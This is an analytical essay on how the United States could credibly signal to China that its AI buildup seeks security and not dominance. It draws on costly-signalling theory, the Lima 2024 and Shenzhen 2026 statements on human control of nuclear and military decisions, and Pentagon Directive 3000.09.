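# How the United States could reassure China that its AI buildup is not a bid for dominance

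## Why a buildup can look like a bid for dominance, and what reassurance means

In international relations, reassurance means words or acts by which one state tries to convince a rival that it does not intend to threaten the rival's vital interests. Scholars have studied Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions to the West at the end of the Cold War as a leading case. Reassurance matters for AI because the United States and China are the main competitors in the technology, both have armed forces that want to use it, and the American government has named dominance as its aim. Officials in Beijing have to guess what "dominance" means. It could mean that Washington wants American companies to sell most of the world's AI, or that Washington wants the power to dictate terms to China.

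Scholars simplify the guess by imagining two types of state, a security-seeking one that wants only enough power to be safe and a dominance-seeking one that would use superior power to subordinate others. Real governments mix the two, and an election can change the mixture, but this distinction captures what Beijing most needs to know. If Washington seeks security, China can gain from mutual restraint, in which each side keeps to limits as long as the other does. But if Washington seeks dominance, Chinese restraint only makes dominance easier to achieve.

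### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond in kind. Suppose a state buys tanks because it fears invasion. Its neighbour sees the tanks but can't tell that they are for defence, so it buys tanks too, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) attributes conflicts of this sort to misplaced distrust between states whose goals were compatible.

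In his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether an observer can tell the means of attack from the means of defence. Fortresses, for example, are recognisably defensive because they cannot be used to invade. A security-seeking state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours when defence has the advantage and looks different from attack. It has no such option when attack has the advantage and the two look alike, and each side then also has a reason to move first.

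AI does badly on the second condition. A tank is recognisable as a weapon, but a data centre full of AI chips looks the same whether the company inside is training a customer-service assistant or a system for planning air strikes, and often a single model can do both. A model that finds flaws in software helps the software's owner repair them, but it also helps an intruder break in. Satellite photographs can show a rival how much computing power the United States is building, but they reveal very little about its purpose.

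The argument is less settled on the first condition, since nobody has shown that AI favours attack over defence in general. The worry is instead that a lead may compound. If AI systems can do part of the research that produces better AI systems, a country that is slightly ahead this year may be further ahead next year. In the extreme case, it could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep doing so. Whether any country could reach such a position is disputed, but a rival only has to think it possible for the security dilemma to arise. States ordinarily deal with doubts about another state by waiting to see how it behaves, but waiting is a poor plan if the behaviour that would settle the matter comes too late for China to do anything about it.

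The security dilemma describes a misunderstanding, so it applies only if the United States is in fact seeking security. If the American government did intend to subordinate China, China would be right to be alarmed, and reassurance would be a deception. The discussion below concerns how a security-seeking United States could demonstrate its intentions to China, which must always allow for the possibility that the United States does intend to subordinate it.

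### How Washington and Beijing describe the race

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025) three days after his second inauguration. Section 2 makes it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. "Sustain" implies that the United States is already dominant. The order also gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write a plan.

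The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race", opens with a statement by Trump. He writes that AI and similar technologies could "reshape the global balance of power", which makes it a national security imperative to hold "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the introduction, the science adviser Michael Kratsios, the AI adviser David Sacks and Marco Rubio describe a race for global dominance, compare it with the space race and call the plan "our roadmap to victory". They write that whoever builds the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap "broad economic and military benefits". The White House web page that introduces the plan, *AI Action Plan*, has nearly the same sentence, with "security" instead of "military".

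The plan can be read as harmless, since much of it deals with building permits, the electricity grid, worker training and government procurement. "Dominance" could be a sales term for market leadership, aimed at American voters and companies. But a reader in Beijing could also find the plan threatening without taking any sentence out of context. Its table of contents lists high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies alongside the civilian construction programme, tighter enforcement of export controls on AI chips, the closing of gaps in controls on chip-making equipment, and a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

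A rival can learn more from boastful language than from friendly language. A government seeking dominance normally has a reason to hide its aims, so a rival learns little when it announces peaceful intent. An announcement of dominance is more believable because it goes against that incentive. The inference is far from safe, because politicians also exaggerate at home, and negotiators pretend to want more than they do to get a better bargain. But the American texts probably make China at least slightly more inclined to believe that the United States seeks dominance, and Washington gets no diplomatic benefit from them.

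The Chinese reading of US policy as a bid for dominance was official well before 2025. After Secretary of State Antony Blinken set out the Biden administration's China policy in May 2022, the PRC Foreign Ministry's *Reality Check* (2022) accused him of "an attempt at full-blown containment and suppression of China". Another indictment followed in February 2023. Its section on technology, reproduced in China Daily's *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023) and subtitled "Monopoly and Suppression", charges the United States with using monopoly power and technology restrictions to hold back other countries' scientific and economic development. Bloomberg's *China Blasts US for Military, Cultural ‘Hegemony’ as Ties Sour* described the text as a 4,000-word article from the official Xinhua News Agency, while Consortium News (2023) republished it as a foreign ministry statement. Either way, it had the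 ministry's support. China Daily reported that the ministry's spokesman Wang Wenbin publicly backed it and said that it had exposed the harm American hegemony had done to world peace.

Two weeks later, Xi Jinping made the same charge. He told delegates to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets every March, that Western countries led by the United States had pursued "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China", and that this had brought severe challenges to the country's development, according to a Xinhua account carried by Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2023). *Xi decries US-led 'suppression' of China*, an AFP report in the Bangkok Post, described the remarks as a rare direct criticism. It added that Washington had recently tightened its sanctions on Chinese chipmakers and that Xi was urging private companies to innovate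 and rely less on imports.

Official texts may not reflect what leaders privately believe. A government that wants its companies to stop buying American chips has good reason to tell them that America is strangling China, whether or not it believes this. Still, China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese elite politics, treats Xi's remark as unusually pointed for a Chinese leader and as part of a longer shift in which the leadership grew increasingly preoccupied with obstacles to the country's rise. In October 2022, Xi had given national security its own section in his report to the Party Congress for the first time.

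Beijing settled on the language of containment under a different American president, before the White House adopted the slogan of dominance, so dropping the slogan would not resolve the complaint. Better wording may be worth adopting, but Beijing objects largely to U.S. actions, notably chip restrictions.

### When a signal changes a belief

The United States would say that it does not seek to subordinate China whether it wanted security or dominance, since a state seeking dominance would also like China to relax. A statement that both types of state could make equally easily is cheap talk, and a sensible listener gives it little weight. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) models formally how states might overcome this problem, and most later work on the question builds on that model.

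Kydd distinguishes trustworthy from untrustworthy states. In the usual set-up, a trustworthy state likes mutual cooperation best, while an untrustworthy state would rather exploit a partner who cooperates. Neither state knows which type the other is, and cooperating with an untrustworthy one is the worst outcome. Kydd's central finding is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation.

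Some concessions leave a state exposed for a while if the other side fails to respond. A trustworthy state may accept that risk because mutual cooperation is the outcome it wants most. An untrustworthy state gains less from cooperation, so it has less reason to take the risk, but it might still make the concession to lull its partner and exploit it later. The concession therefore has to be large enough to make that deception a bad gamble, yet small enough that a trustworthy state will still make it. Kydd's result is conditional because a concession of the right size may not exist.

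Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Beijing sees a 20% chance that Washington is security-seeking. This is its prior, the belief it holds before a new signal arrives. Suppose also that Beijing will match American restraint only if that probability rises above 50%.

Washington first issues a friendly statement. A security-seeking government would make it with probability 0.9 and a dominance-seeking government with probability 0.8. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, Beijing should now believe:

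(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 22%

The statement has moved the estimate by two percentage points, and Beijing does nothing.

Now suppose that Washington takes a costly step instead, one that a security-seeker would take with probability 0.6 and a dominance-seeker with probability 0.1:

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 60%

The step raises Beijing's confidence that the United States is a security-seeker from 20% to 60%, above the 50% at which Beijing reciprocates. A security-seeker is less likely to take the step than to make a friendly statement. But the step is more persuasive, because a security-seeker is six times as likely as a dominance-seeker to take it and only slightly more likely to make the statement. To move Beijing from 20% to above 50%, that ratio has to be greater than 4 to 1. In principle a dozen friendly statements would add up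 to that, but only if each were independent evidence. They aren't, because a dominance-seeker willing to make one reassuring statement would readily make eleven more.

Beijing can also learn from inaction. If it expected the costly step and Washington did not take it, the same formula gives (0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9), or 10%, down from 20%. So a proposal that raises hopes and then fails in Washington can leave matters worse than no proposal at all.

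The 50% threshold also depends on what China stands to gain or lose. Let G be what China gains by holding back when the United States is security-seeking, and L what it loses by holding back when the United States is dominance-seeking. Holding back makes sense when the chance that the United States is security-seeking exceeds L ÷ (G + L). The threshold is 50% if G and L are equal, but it rises to 75% if L is three times G, and the step that worked above then fails. A government that thinks its own survival could be at stake will set L very high. The idea that an AI lead compounds therefore makes reassurance harder even where it doesn't change China's prior, because it raises L.

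This calculation would fail if Beijing's prior were exactly zero, because no ratio could move it. In Yoder's account, reassurance can arise only if there is uncertainty, the two states' goals do not clash too badly, and the doubtful state can protect itself in ways that hurt the other. The third condition gives the United States a motive to reassure China, since a distrustful China can answer the American buildup with one of its own. The formula also assumes that Beijing recognises the American sacrifice for what it is, which a long history of distrust can prevent.

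### Four ways for a signal to cost something

A costly signal is a statement or act whose cost makes it less attractive to a state that does not mean it. The cost can be money, but it can also be lost votes, lost reputation or lost military options. For a couple of decades, scholars worked with two kinds of costly signal, which James Fearon had set out in 1997. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) expanded these to four by classifying costs according to whether the sender bears them now or later, and whether the amount depends on the sender keeping its word.

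In October 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied Quek's scheme to AI in a brief for policymakers. The examples in the table come from that brief.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the outset, whatever it does afterwards | Large investments in facilities for testing AI systems |
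| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Accounting tools for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the outset, but it can recover them by following through | Investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

Measures usually combine several kinds of cost. Quek gives the example of a nuclear base on an ally's soil, where construction is a sunk cost and guarding and staffing the base each year are installments. A national centre for testing AI would combine both in the same way. A government can stop paying installments, unlike sunk costs, so a rival has to guess whether the next administration will continue them. Quek suggests that the sender may also need to tie its hands to make such a signal believable.

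He then tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each read about a Country X that threatens war over territory and sends a signal costing 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, then judged how likely X was to carry out the threat. A high cost raised credibility for all four kinds, but a low cost raised it only where X could recover it by following through. This modestly supports the idea that small gestures do little, but it needs a good deal of caution here because the participants were judging a threat, the opposite of a reassurance, and Quek deliberately left out real countries, past behaviour and prior beliefs, all of which matter a great deal between Washington and Beijing.

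The CSET list also shows that a measure can be expensive without reassuring anyone. A dominance-seeking United States would want well-tested AI weapons and models that its engineers understand, perhaps even more than a security-seeking one would. Spending on testing facilities and interpretability research, however large, therefore does little to show China which type it faces. Chip accounting is more promising if the results go to an outsider, because a state with a secret military project has more to lose from an honest count than a state without one. In Kydd's terms, a measure reassures if it would burden a dominance-seeking state more than a security-seeking one.

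Private companies complicate signalling in a way that earlier theories did not have to address. CSET points out that firms lead much of the innovation in AI and may have interests at odds with those of their home countries, and that signals from several senders can contradict one another. Much of the American buildup that Beijing sees is corporate spending, and Beijing may read each data centre as a message from Washington even though Washington did not intend it as one.

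### Why reassurance costs honest governments too

The ideal reassuring signal would do great harm to a state seeking dominance and none to a state seeking security. Tying hands, or making a public promise that carries a penalty if broken, seems to fit, because a government that intends to keep its promise never faces the penalty. This often works quite well for threats. A leader who publicly vows to defend a territory and then backs down looks weak to voters, which makes the vow credible, and a leader who means it loses nothing by making it.

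Yoder argues that the device works much less well for promises of restraint. Publics tend to be hawkish towards rivals, so a leader who drops a concession to an adversary is unlikely to suffer for it at home. The experiments he cites found that audiences punish broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. Allies might punish the leader instead, but only if they dislike the return to a harder line and can credibly threaten to turn to other partners. Allies who share Washington's worries about the rival may well welcome the harder line. Leaders also leave office, and their successors' reputations are not tied to the promises they made.

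Most of the remaining ways to reassure a rival hurt the state that uses them. Yoder reviews other scholars' main proposals, which include cutting forces, passing up easy chances to expand, signing arms control agreements and choosing defensive weapons even when offensive ones are more efficient. Each can make a security-seeking state less secure. A state that shrinks its army to reassure one rival has fewer forces to use against another. Similarly, if the United States held back a military AI system to reassure China, it would also be without that system against Russia.

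He argues that an evenly balanced agreement reassures poorly, because a state seeking dominance might also sign it if it expected to gain more than the other side. To signal good intentions credibly, the terms have to favour the other side. This is his least comfortable point for an American negotiator, because critics in Congress would be right to call such a deal lopsided, and the deal would reassure China only because it was.

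These drawbacks also weaken the signal. Suppose they halved the probability that a security-seeking Washington would take the step in the example, from 0.6 to 0.3, while a dominance-seeker's probability stayed at 0.1. Beijing's belief that Washington seeks security would then rise only to 43%, short of the threshold. When honest governments hesitate, the step becomes weaker evidence for those that do take it, and what remains are smaller gestures that a dishonest government can copy.

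Yoder's case is theoretical. He draws it from the signals that scholars have proposed, and he grants that how often states can tie their hands without sacrifice is an empirical question. He does not go nearly as far as the school of thought that considers reassurance impossible. Another school holds that security-seeking states can recognise each other fairly readily, but he argues that its models reach this conclusion by leaving out shifts in power and the sacrifices honest senders make.

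The second omission bears directly on AI. A rising state has to behave well while it is weak, so its good behaviour reveals little about what it will do once it is strong. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s. It had done little to challenge the international order, but American observers knew that an ambitious China would have behaved the same way, and the United States hedged against it. A compounding lead in AI would reverse the roles. The United States is the established power, but in this scenario it would also be the one pulling away, and Beijing would have to judge how it would act some years from now, when it had fewer reasons to be careful. Beijing would learn as little from American moderation today, while China can still respond, as Washington learned from Chinese moderation twenty years ago. It would learn more from steps that limit what a future American government could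 do, but a security-seeking government would also find those steps the hardest to take.

Beijing may also be unable to tell why Washington has taken a step. If Washington lets an American company sell more chips to China, the motive could be restraint or revenue, and a step taken for revenue is poor evidence about military intentions.

Meanwhile the two governments are bargaining over other matters, including Taiwan, and each wants to look unyielding. Reassurance can support deterrence in these disputes because, as the economist Thomas Schelling observed, threats depend on it. "Stop or I'll shoot" works only if the person expects not to be shot after stopping. Likewise, if Beijing concludes that the United States will try to suppress China whatever China does, it has no reason to give in to American threats.

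## Human control over nuclear and military decisions: Lima 2024 and Shenzhen 2026

A statement is the easiest thing for Washington to offer Beijing, and the two governments have had a shared one on AI and nuclear weapons since 2024. President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November of that year, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, in their last meeting before Trump returned to office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

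The sentence does not mention AI, but the paragraph around it is about AI. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, also told reporters in Lima that the sentence was an important statement about where AI and nuclear doctrine meet (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

Biden and Xi signed no document in Lima. Each government published its own summary, or readout, and Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* presents both. The sentence on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons is the same in each except for the verb: the presidents "affirmed" the need for it in the American text and "stressed" it in the Chinese foreign ministry's English text. On AI more broadly, the leaders in the American version also see a need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, while the Chinese version mentions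 only international cooperation and AI "for good and for all". Only the White House adds that both leaders want militaries to develop AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Both governments have therefore publicly addressed the decision to use nuclear weapons, but only Washington has addressed military AI in general.

The Chinese summary also has Biden saying that the United States does not seek a new Cold War, does not want to change China's system and does not aim its alliances at China. None of these reassurances appears in the White House summary. Biden may have given them so often that his staff no longer thought them worth reporting. But a private assurance that his staff leave out of the public account is even easier for a president to give than a public one. In the Chinese summary, Xi warned that trust would suffer if the United States "always says one thing but does another",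 which suggests that he judged such assurances by whether American actions matched them.

### Why one sentence took more than a year

Hardly anyone wants a machine to decide on nuclear war, but according to Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, the United States and China took over a year to negotiate an agreement to keep that decision under human control. He writes that Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing with Washington would put some visible distance between Beijing and Moscow.

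The public record fits this account fairly well. Biden and Xi agreed to work on AI risks when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, but Sullivan later told reporters in Lima that they had not reached an agreement on nuclear decisions at that meeting. In September 2024, China declined to endorse a Seoul summit's document on military AI, which included a line on human control of nuclear weapons. A reporter in Lima cited this refusal and asked why Beijing had changed its position. Sullivan replied that he could not speak to Chinese decision-making.

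Beijing also had a reason for caution that had little to do with AI. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that any talks about nuclear weapons would end in a request to stop building while China was still far behind. The Pentagon estimated that China had 500 operational warheads, compared with 1,770 deployed by the United States. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that Washington had been pressing China for months to discuss nuclear arms, and that official talks had briefly resumed a year earlier and then stalled.

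Sullivan told reporters that arms control concerns how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them, while nuclear risk reduction covers all the practices that help states avoid mistakes and miscalculation. This distinction may have made the sentence easier for China to accept, because human control is a matter of risk reduction and agreeing to it did not require China to change its missile programme.

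This history relies heavily on Sullivan's account, and he had an interest in presenting the result as hard won. China's foreign ministry did not immediately respond to a request for comment. If Sullivan is right, China eventually agreed to an American request for the affirmation, at some risk to its relations with Moscow. That makes the affirmation better evidence of Chinese intentions than of American ones. China first made such a statement at the Lima meeting, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), but the United States had been making it for years.

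### What American policy already required

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made much the same commitment to the other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the summer of 2022. In October 2024, about three weeks before Lima, a White House framework for AI in national security forbade agencies to use AI in ways that would remove the human from those actions. That December, Congress included a policy statement in the annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires positive human action.

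So Biden gave up nothing in Lima that his government had not already given up. A president bent on dominating China could have made the same affirmation, because he would be especially unlikely to hand his most powerful weapons to software he could not overrule. Beijing therefore probably learned no more from it than from the friendly statement in the earlier made-up example, which barely changed its estimate.

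An agreement with China could have made it harder for a later president to abandon the American policy of human control over the use of nuclear weapons. A new president can replace a posture review or a White House framework, and the statement in the defence act carries no penalty. A 2023 bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have barred federal money for such a launch, but Congress did not pass it. The Lima sentence barely made the policy harder to abandon, because neither government attached a consequence to breaking it and Biden had only two months left in office. When a reporter asked whether Trump's team had given any assurance that it would carry out the AI agreement, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not."

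### What the Lima sentence covers

At Lima, the United States also promised China less than its own policy already required. The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the rule in the Nuclear Posture Review includes the word "informing," which extends it to the warnings and advice a president receives before deciding.

Suppose an AI system mistakes a cluster of satellite readings for a missile attack. Another program works out possible responses, chooses targets for each, and puts the one it rates highest at the top of the president's screen. The president, who has perhaps ten minutes to decide, approves it. The United States has kept to what it affirmed in Lima, because a human controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons, even though software supplied both the false warning and the plan of attack.

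The two governments also left "human control" undefined. The term might allow a system that launches unless somebody stops it, or one that a president has authorised in advance to retaliate if an attack destroys the capital.

For China, the larger gap in the Lima affirmation is probably that it doesn't cover the use of AI to find Chinese missiles and submarines. A country with a small arsenal can retaliate only if enough of its weapons survive a first strike. If American AI became good enough at tracking those weapons, a president could order a disarming attack, conventional or nuclear, without violating the affirmation. The affirmation addresses the danger that a machine will start a war by mistake, but Beijing's main complaint about the United States is about the intentions of people in Washington.

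Neither side can check the other's compliance. Sullivan points out that missiles and warheads have signatures a rival can detect and count, while it is much harder to discern everything an algorithm can do and what its owner uses it for. Human control may be even harder to verify than an algorithm's abilities, since the same software on the same computers could wait for a person's approval one day and act without it the next.

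### The Shenzhen understanding

Two years after Lima, the two governments appeared to extend the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to military operations in general. On 19 November 2026 Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, which was hosting the APEC summit. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding on military AI in a CNBC interview. He called the technology SI, for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.

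AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent describing the understanding in three ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

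These would be very different rules. Taken literally, the first would forbid equipment that both navies already have, such as guns that can fire on incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. The last applies only to the start of a major operation, and nobody has said what counts as major. Once a general had given the order to begin, drones could choose their own targets for weeks. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima sentence, since an officer who presses a key on a computer's advice is involved.

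The Chinese account, available in full as the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), matches none of the three. Xi says that the two countries should prevent the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI is always under human control". There is no mention of military decisions or operations, and the text presents the line as Xi's opinion of what should happen. In the Chinese readout from Lima, by contrast, both presidents stressed human control of nuclear use. The passage on what the two sides agreed in Shenzhen promises an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and does not mention AI.

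Xi had also used the phrase at the White House on 24 September, when he called on both countries to keep the development of AI under human control, as the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) reports. An American official told the newspaper that his remarks reflected a growing Chinese concern about whether either government could contain the technology. A rule about who starts a military operation would address only a small part of that concern. Xi's words in Shenzhen are compatible with Bessent's account, but they don't confirm it.

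The public evidence doesn't show whether Trump and Xi agreed on more than China chose to publish or Bessent turned a general remark by Xi into a specific military commitment. The White House circulated Bessent's words on one of its social media accounts but did not answer a request for more detail before publication, according to Frudd's Epoch Times report, *Bessent* (2026). Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. His statement was still a change from September, when he wrote before Xi's visit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

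On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration stating that "A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which showed that the United States and China could agree on a text. All three governments published similar versions that differed mainly in the order of the names, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). The other points that Ozimek lists are a dialogue on nuclear risks, oil products, reform of the United Nations and the International Criminal Court, and none of them concerns human control of weapons. Russia had earlier opposed such language, which might explain why a declaration that needed Putin's signature omitted it, but not why Trump and Xi issued no separate text.

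### What Beijing could learn from the two statements

The content of the Shenzhen understanding could make it a much better signal than the Lima affirmation. Nobody gains militarily by letting a computer decide on nuclear war, but a country with superior AI might gain a lot by letting it run conventional operations faster than people can follow. A country that promised to keep people in charge of those operations would give up part of that advantage, and the loss would matter most to a state that planned to use its lead to subordinate others. In Kydd's terms, such a promise might separate trustworthy states from untrustworthy ones.

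The promise can reassure China only if it rules out something the United States would otherwise do. Bessent's narrowest version probably rules out nothing, because no American commander is known to want a machine to begin a major operation unasked, and Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons already calls for human judgment over the use of force. His broadest version would rule out a lot, but there is no sign that the Pentagon has changed any programme to comply with it. Frudd reports that in September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities. This doesn't contradict Bessent, since people can be in charge of the new command, but an analyst in Beijing would likely give it more weight than a television interview.

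Other American statements and actions that week also worked against reassurance. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. In the CNBC interview, Bessent described Chinese AI models as dangerous and insisted that the United States "must stay ahead". He saw no conflict with the human-involvement rule, which in his view has "nothing to do with competition". He may well be right that two rivals can share a safety rule, as rival airlines do, but this also means that the rule is very weak evidence of how either intends to treat the other. Chinese commentary focused on American conduct. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from a state-run newspaper, repeats Xi's line on human control and then quotes He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, who wanted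 "concrete steps" from Washington on the frictions it had introduced, including the chip rule.

Something similar had happened in Lima, where Xi used his opening remarks to attack American export controls and Sullivan told reporters that the administration would keep them to the end of its term and urge Trump's team to do the same. The sentence on nuclear weapons may have earned Washington some credit, but Beijing was also thinking about the chip controls at the same meeting.

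Sullivan presented the Lima sentence as a simple principle and a sensible place to start, not as proof of American goodwill. He told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. The danger he described was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. Outside analysts also gave the sentence some weight. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* identifies it as the one notable development in an American readout that largely repeated the previous year's. In CNA's *Trump looms large over meeting between Biden and Xi*, Robert Daly of the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, calls it the "first kind of nuclear agreement" that the United States has had with China.

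Daly's description overlooks the June 1998 agreement between Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin not to aim strategic nuclear weapons at each other's countries. Neither government could verify that promise either, and each could have quickly reversed it. It did not lead to nuclear arms control between the two countries, so it is a discouraging precedent for the idea that an easy first agreement leads to harder ones.

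The argument that such statements establish a shared norm is somewhat stronger, because a norm can be useful even between states that distrust each other. If Chinese officers believe that an American launch needs a human decision, they may be slightly slower to mistake a computer fault for an attack, whatever they think of American ambitions. Such statements can also last. Ronald Reagan used the sentence about nuclear war in 1984, the United States and the Soviet Union adopted it jointly in 1985, and three presidents endorsed it again in Shenzhen. But the limits on weapons have not lasted. New START, the treaty that capped deployed American and Russian strategic warheads, had expired in February 2026, and the Shenzhen summit ended without a concrete commitment to arms control talks, as ABP Live's *‘Nuclear War Must Never Be Fought’* reports.

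The United Nations General Assembly also tested how far the norm has spread in late 2025, when it adopted by a large majority a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into the command and control of nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China appears to have abstained. Opposing the resolution doesn't imply support for machine control, since nuclear-armed states often vote against disarmament resolutions over wording or principle, and the policy statement in the American defence act did not change. Still, the United States passed up an easy opportunity to repeat in public what it had told China in Lima, which gives China little reason to rely on that commitment when keeping it becomes difficult.

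Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami. If both governments published a text there, it would at least show that China accepts Bessent's account. To be evidence of American intentions, the text would also have to cover the uses of AI that Beijing has most reason to fear, starting with warning and targeting, which were not covered in Lima. Congress could help by making the American promise harder to drop. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills intended to preserve human accountability and judgment as the armed forces adopt AI, but neither has passed.

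## Openness about military AI: published rules and the Political Declaration

Besides making joint statements with Beijing, Washington can show it how the US armed forces handle AI. It can publish its doctrine, the reviews a weapon must pass and the standards for testing it, and announce exercises in advance. China could then check American behaviour against the published rules, which it cannot do with the sentence from Lima.

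Advance notice of exercises has the best record. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the United States, the Soviet Union and most of Europe agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. At Stockholm in 1986 they lowered the threshold to 13,000, doubled the notice to 42 days and accepted inspections. These rules made it harder to disguise preparations for a surprise attack as an exercise, and losing that option mattered little to a state that planned no such attack.

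Published rules on AI could also help in an accident. If an American drone fires on a Chinese ship, Beijing has to work out whether anyone ordered the attack. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* cites research suggesting that security experts are less forgiving of errors by AI-directed systems than of human errors, partly because they want to punish the rival for handing lethal decisions to a machine. The article urges officials to tell adversaries as well as allies how they divide work between people and machines.

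But openness can alarm a rival by showing what a weapon can do. Suppose the Pentagon published a test in which AI-guided drones found nine out of ten mobile missile launchers. The report would confirm China's fear that American AI could make a disarming strike possible. Openness can also expose weaknesses. If the report revealed which camouflage fooled the drones, any enemy could use it. Governments therefore tend to publish their procedures and withhold their results, although the results would be more informative. China has a further reason to be wary, because concealment protects its smaller arsenal, and it may see a request for mutual openness from the stronger side as an attempt to locate targets.

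### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American text is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. The new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find and rank them.

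The directive's central rule is that weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. American officials sometimes make it sound stricter. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published in June 2026, a Defense Department official claims that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Chinese analysts can read the directive and see that it contains no such requirement.

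DoD Directive 3000.09 requires most autonomous weapons to pass two senior reviews. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask for instructions. The second review comes before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research, and the officials check the test results, the training of the troops and a completed legal review. An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions or targets change substantially.

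Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other objects. The second exemption is sensible because nobody could approve every shot at a salvo. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver probably matters more to Beijing than the exemptions, since the need would seem most urgent on the eve of a war with China.

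The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons or to systems that are not weapons, so it probably leaves out much of the software that sifts intelligence and suggests targets to a headquarters. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran. The directive therefore does little to fill the gaps the Lima affirmation left in warning and targeting.

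The Pentagon publishes its rules for reviewing lethal autonomous weapons but not the outcomes of those reviews. Nine months after it updated the rules, Directive 3000.09, it was still quiet about the reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Rejecting a militarily useful weapon would be some evidence of restraint, but China can't tell whether U.S. officials have ever done so.

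### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

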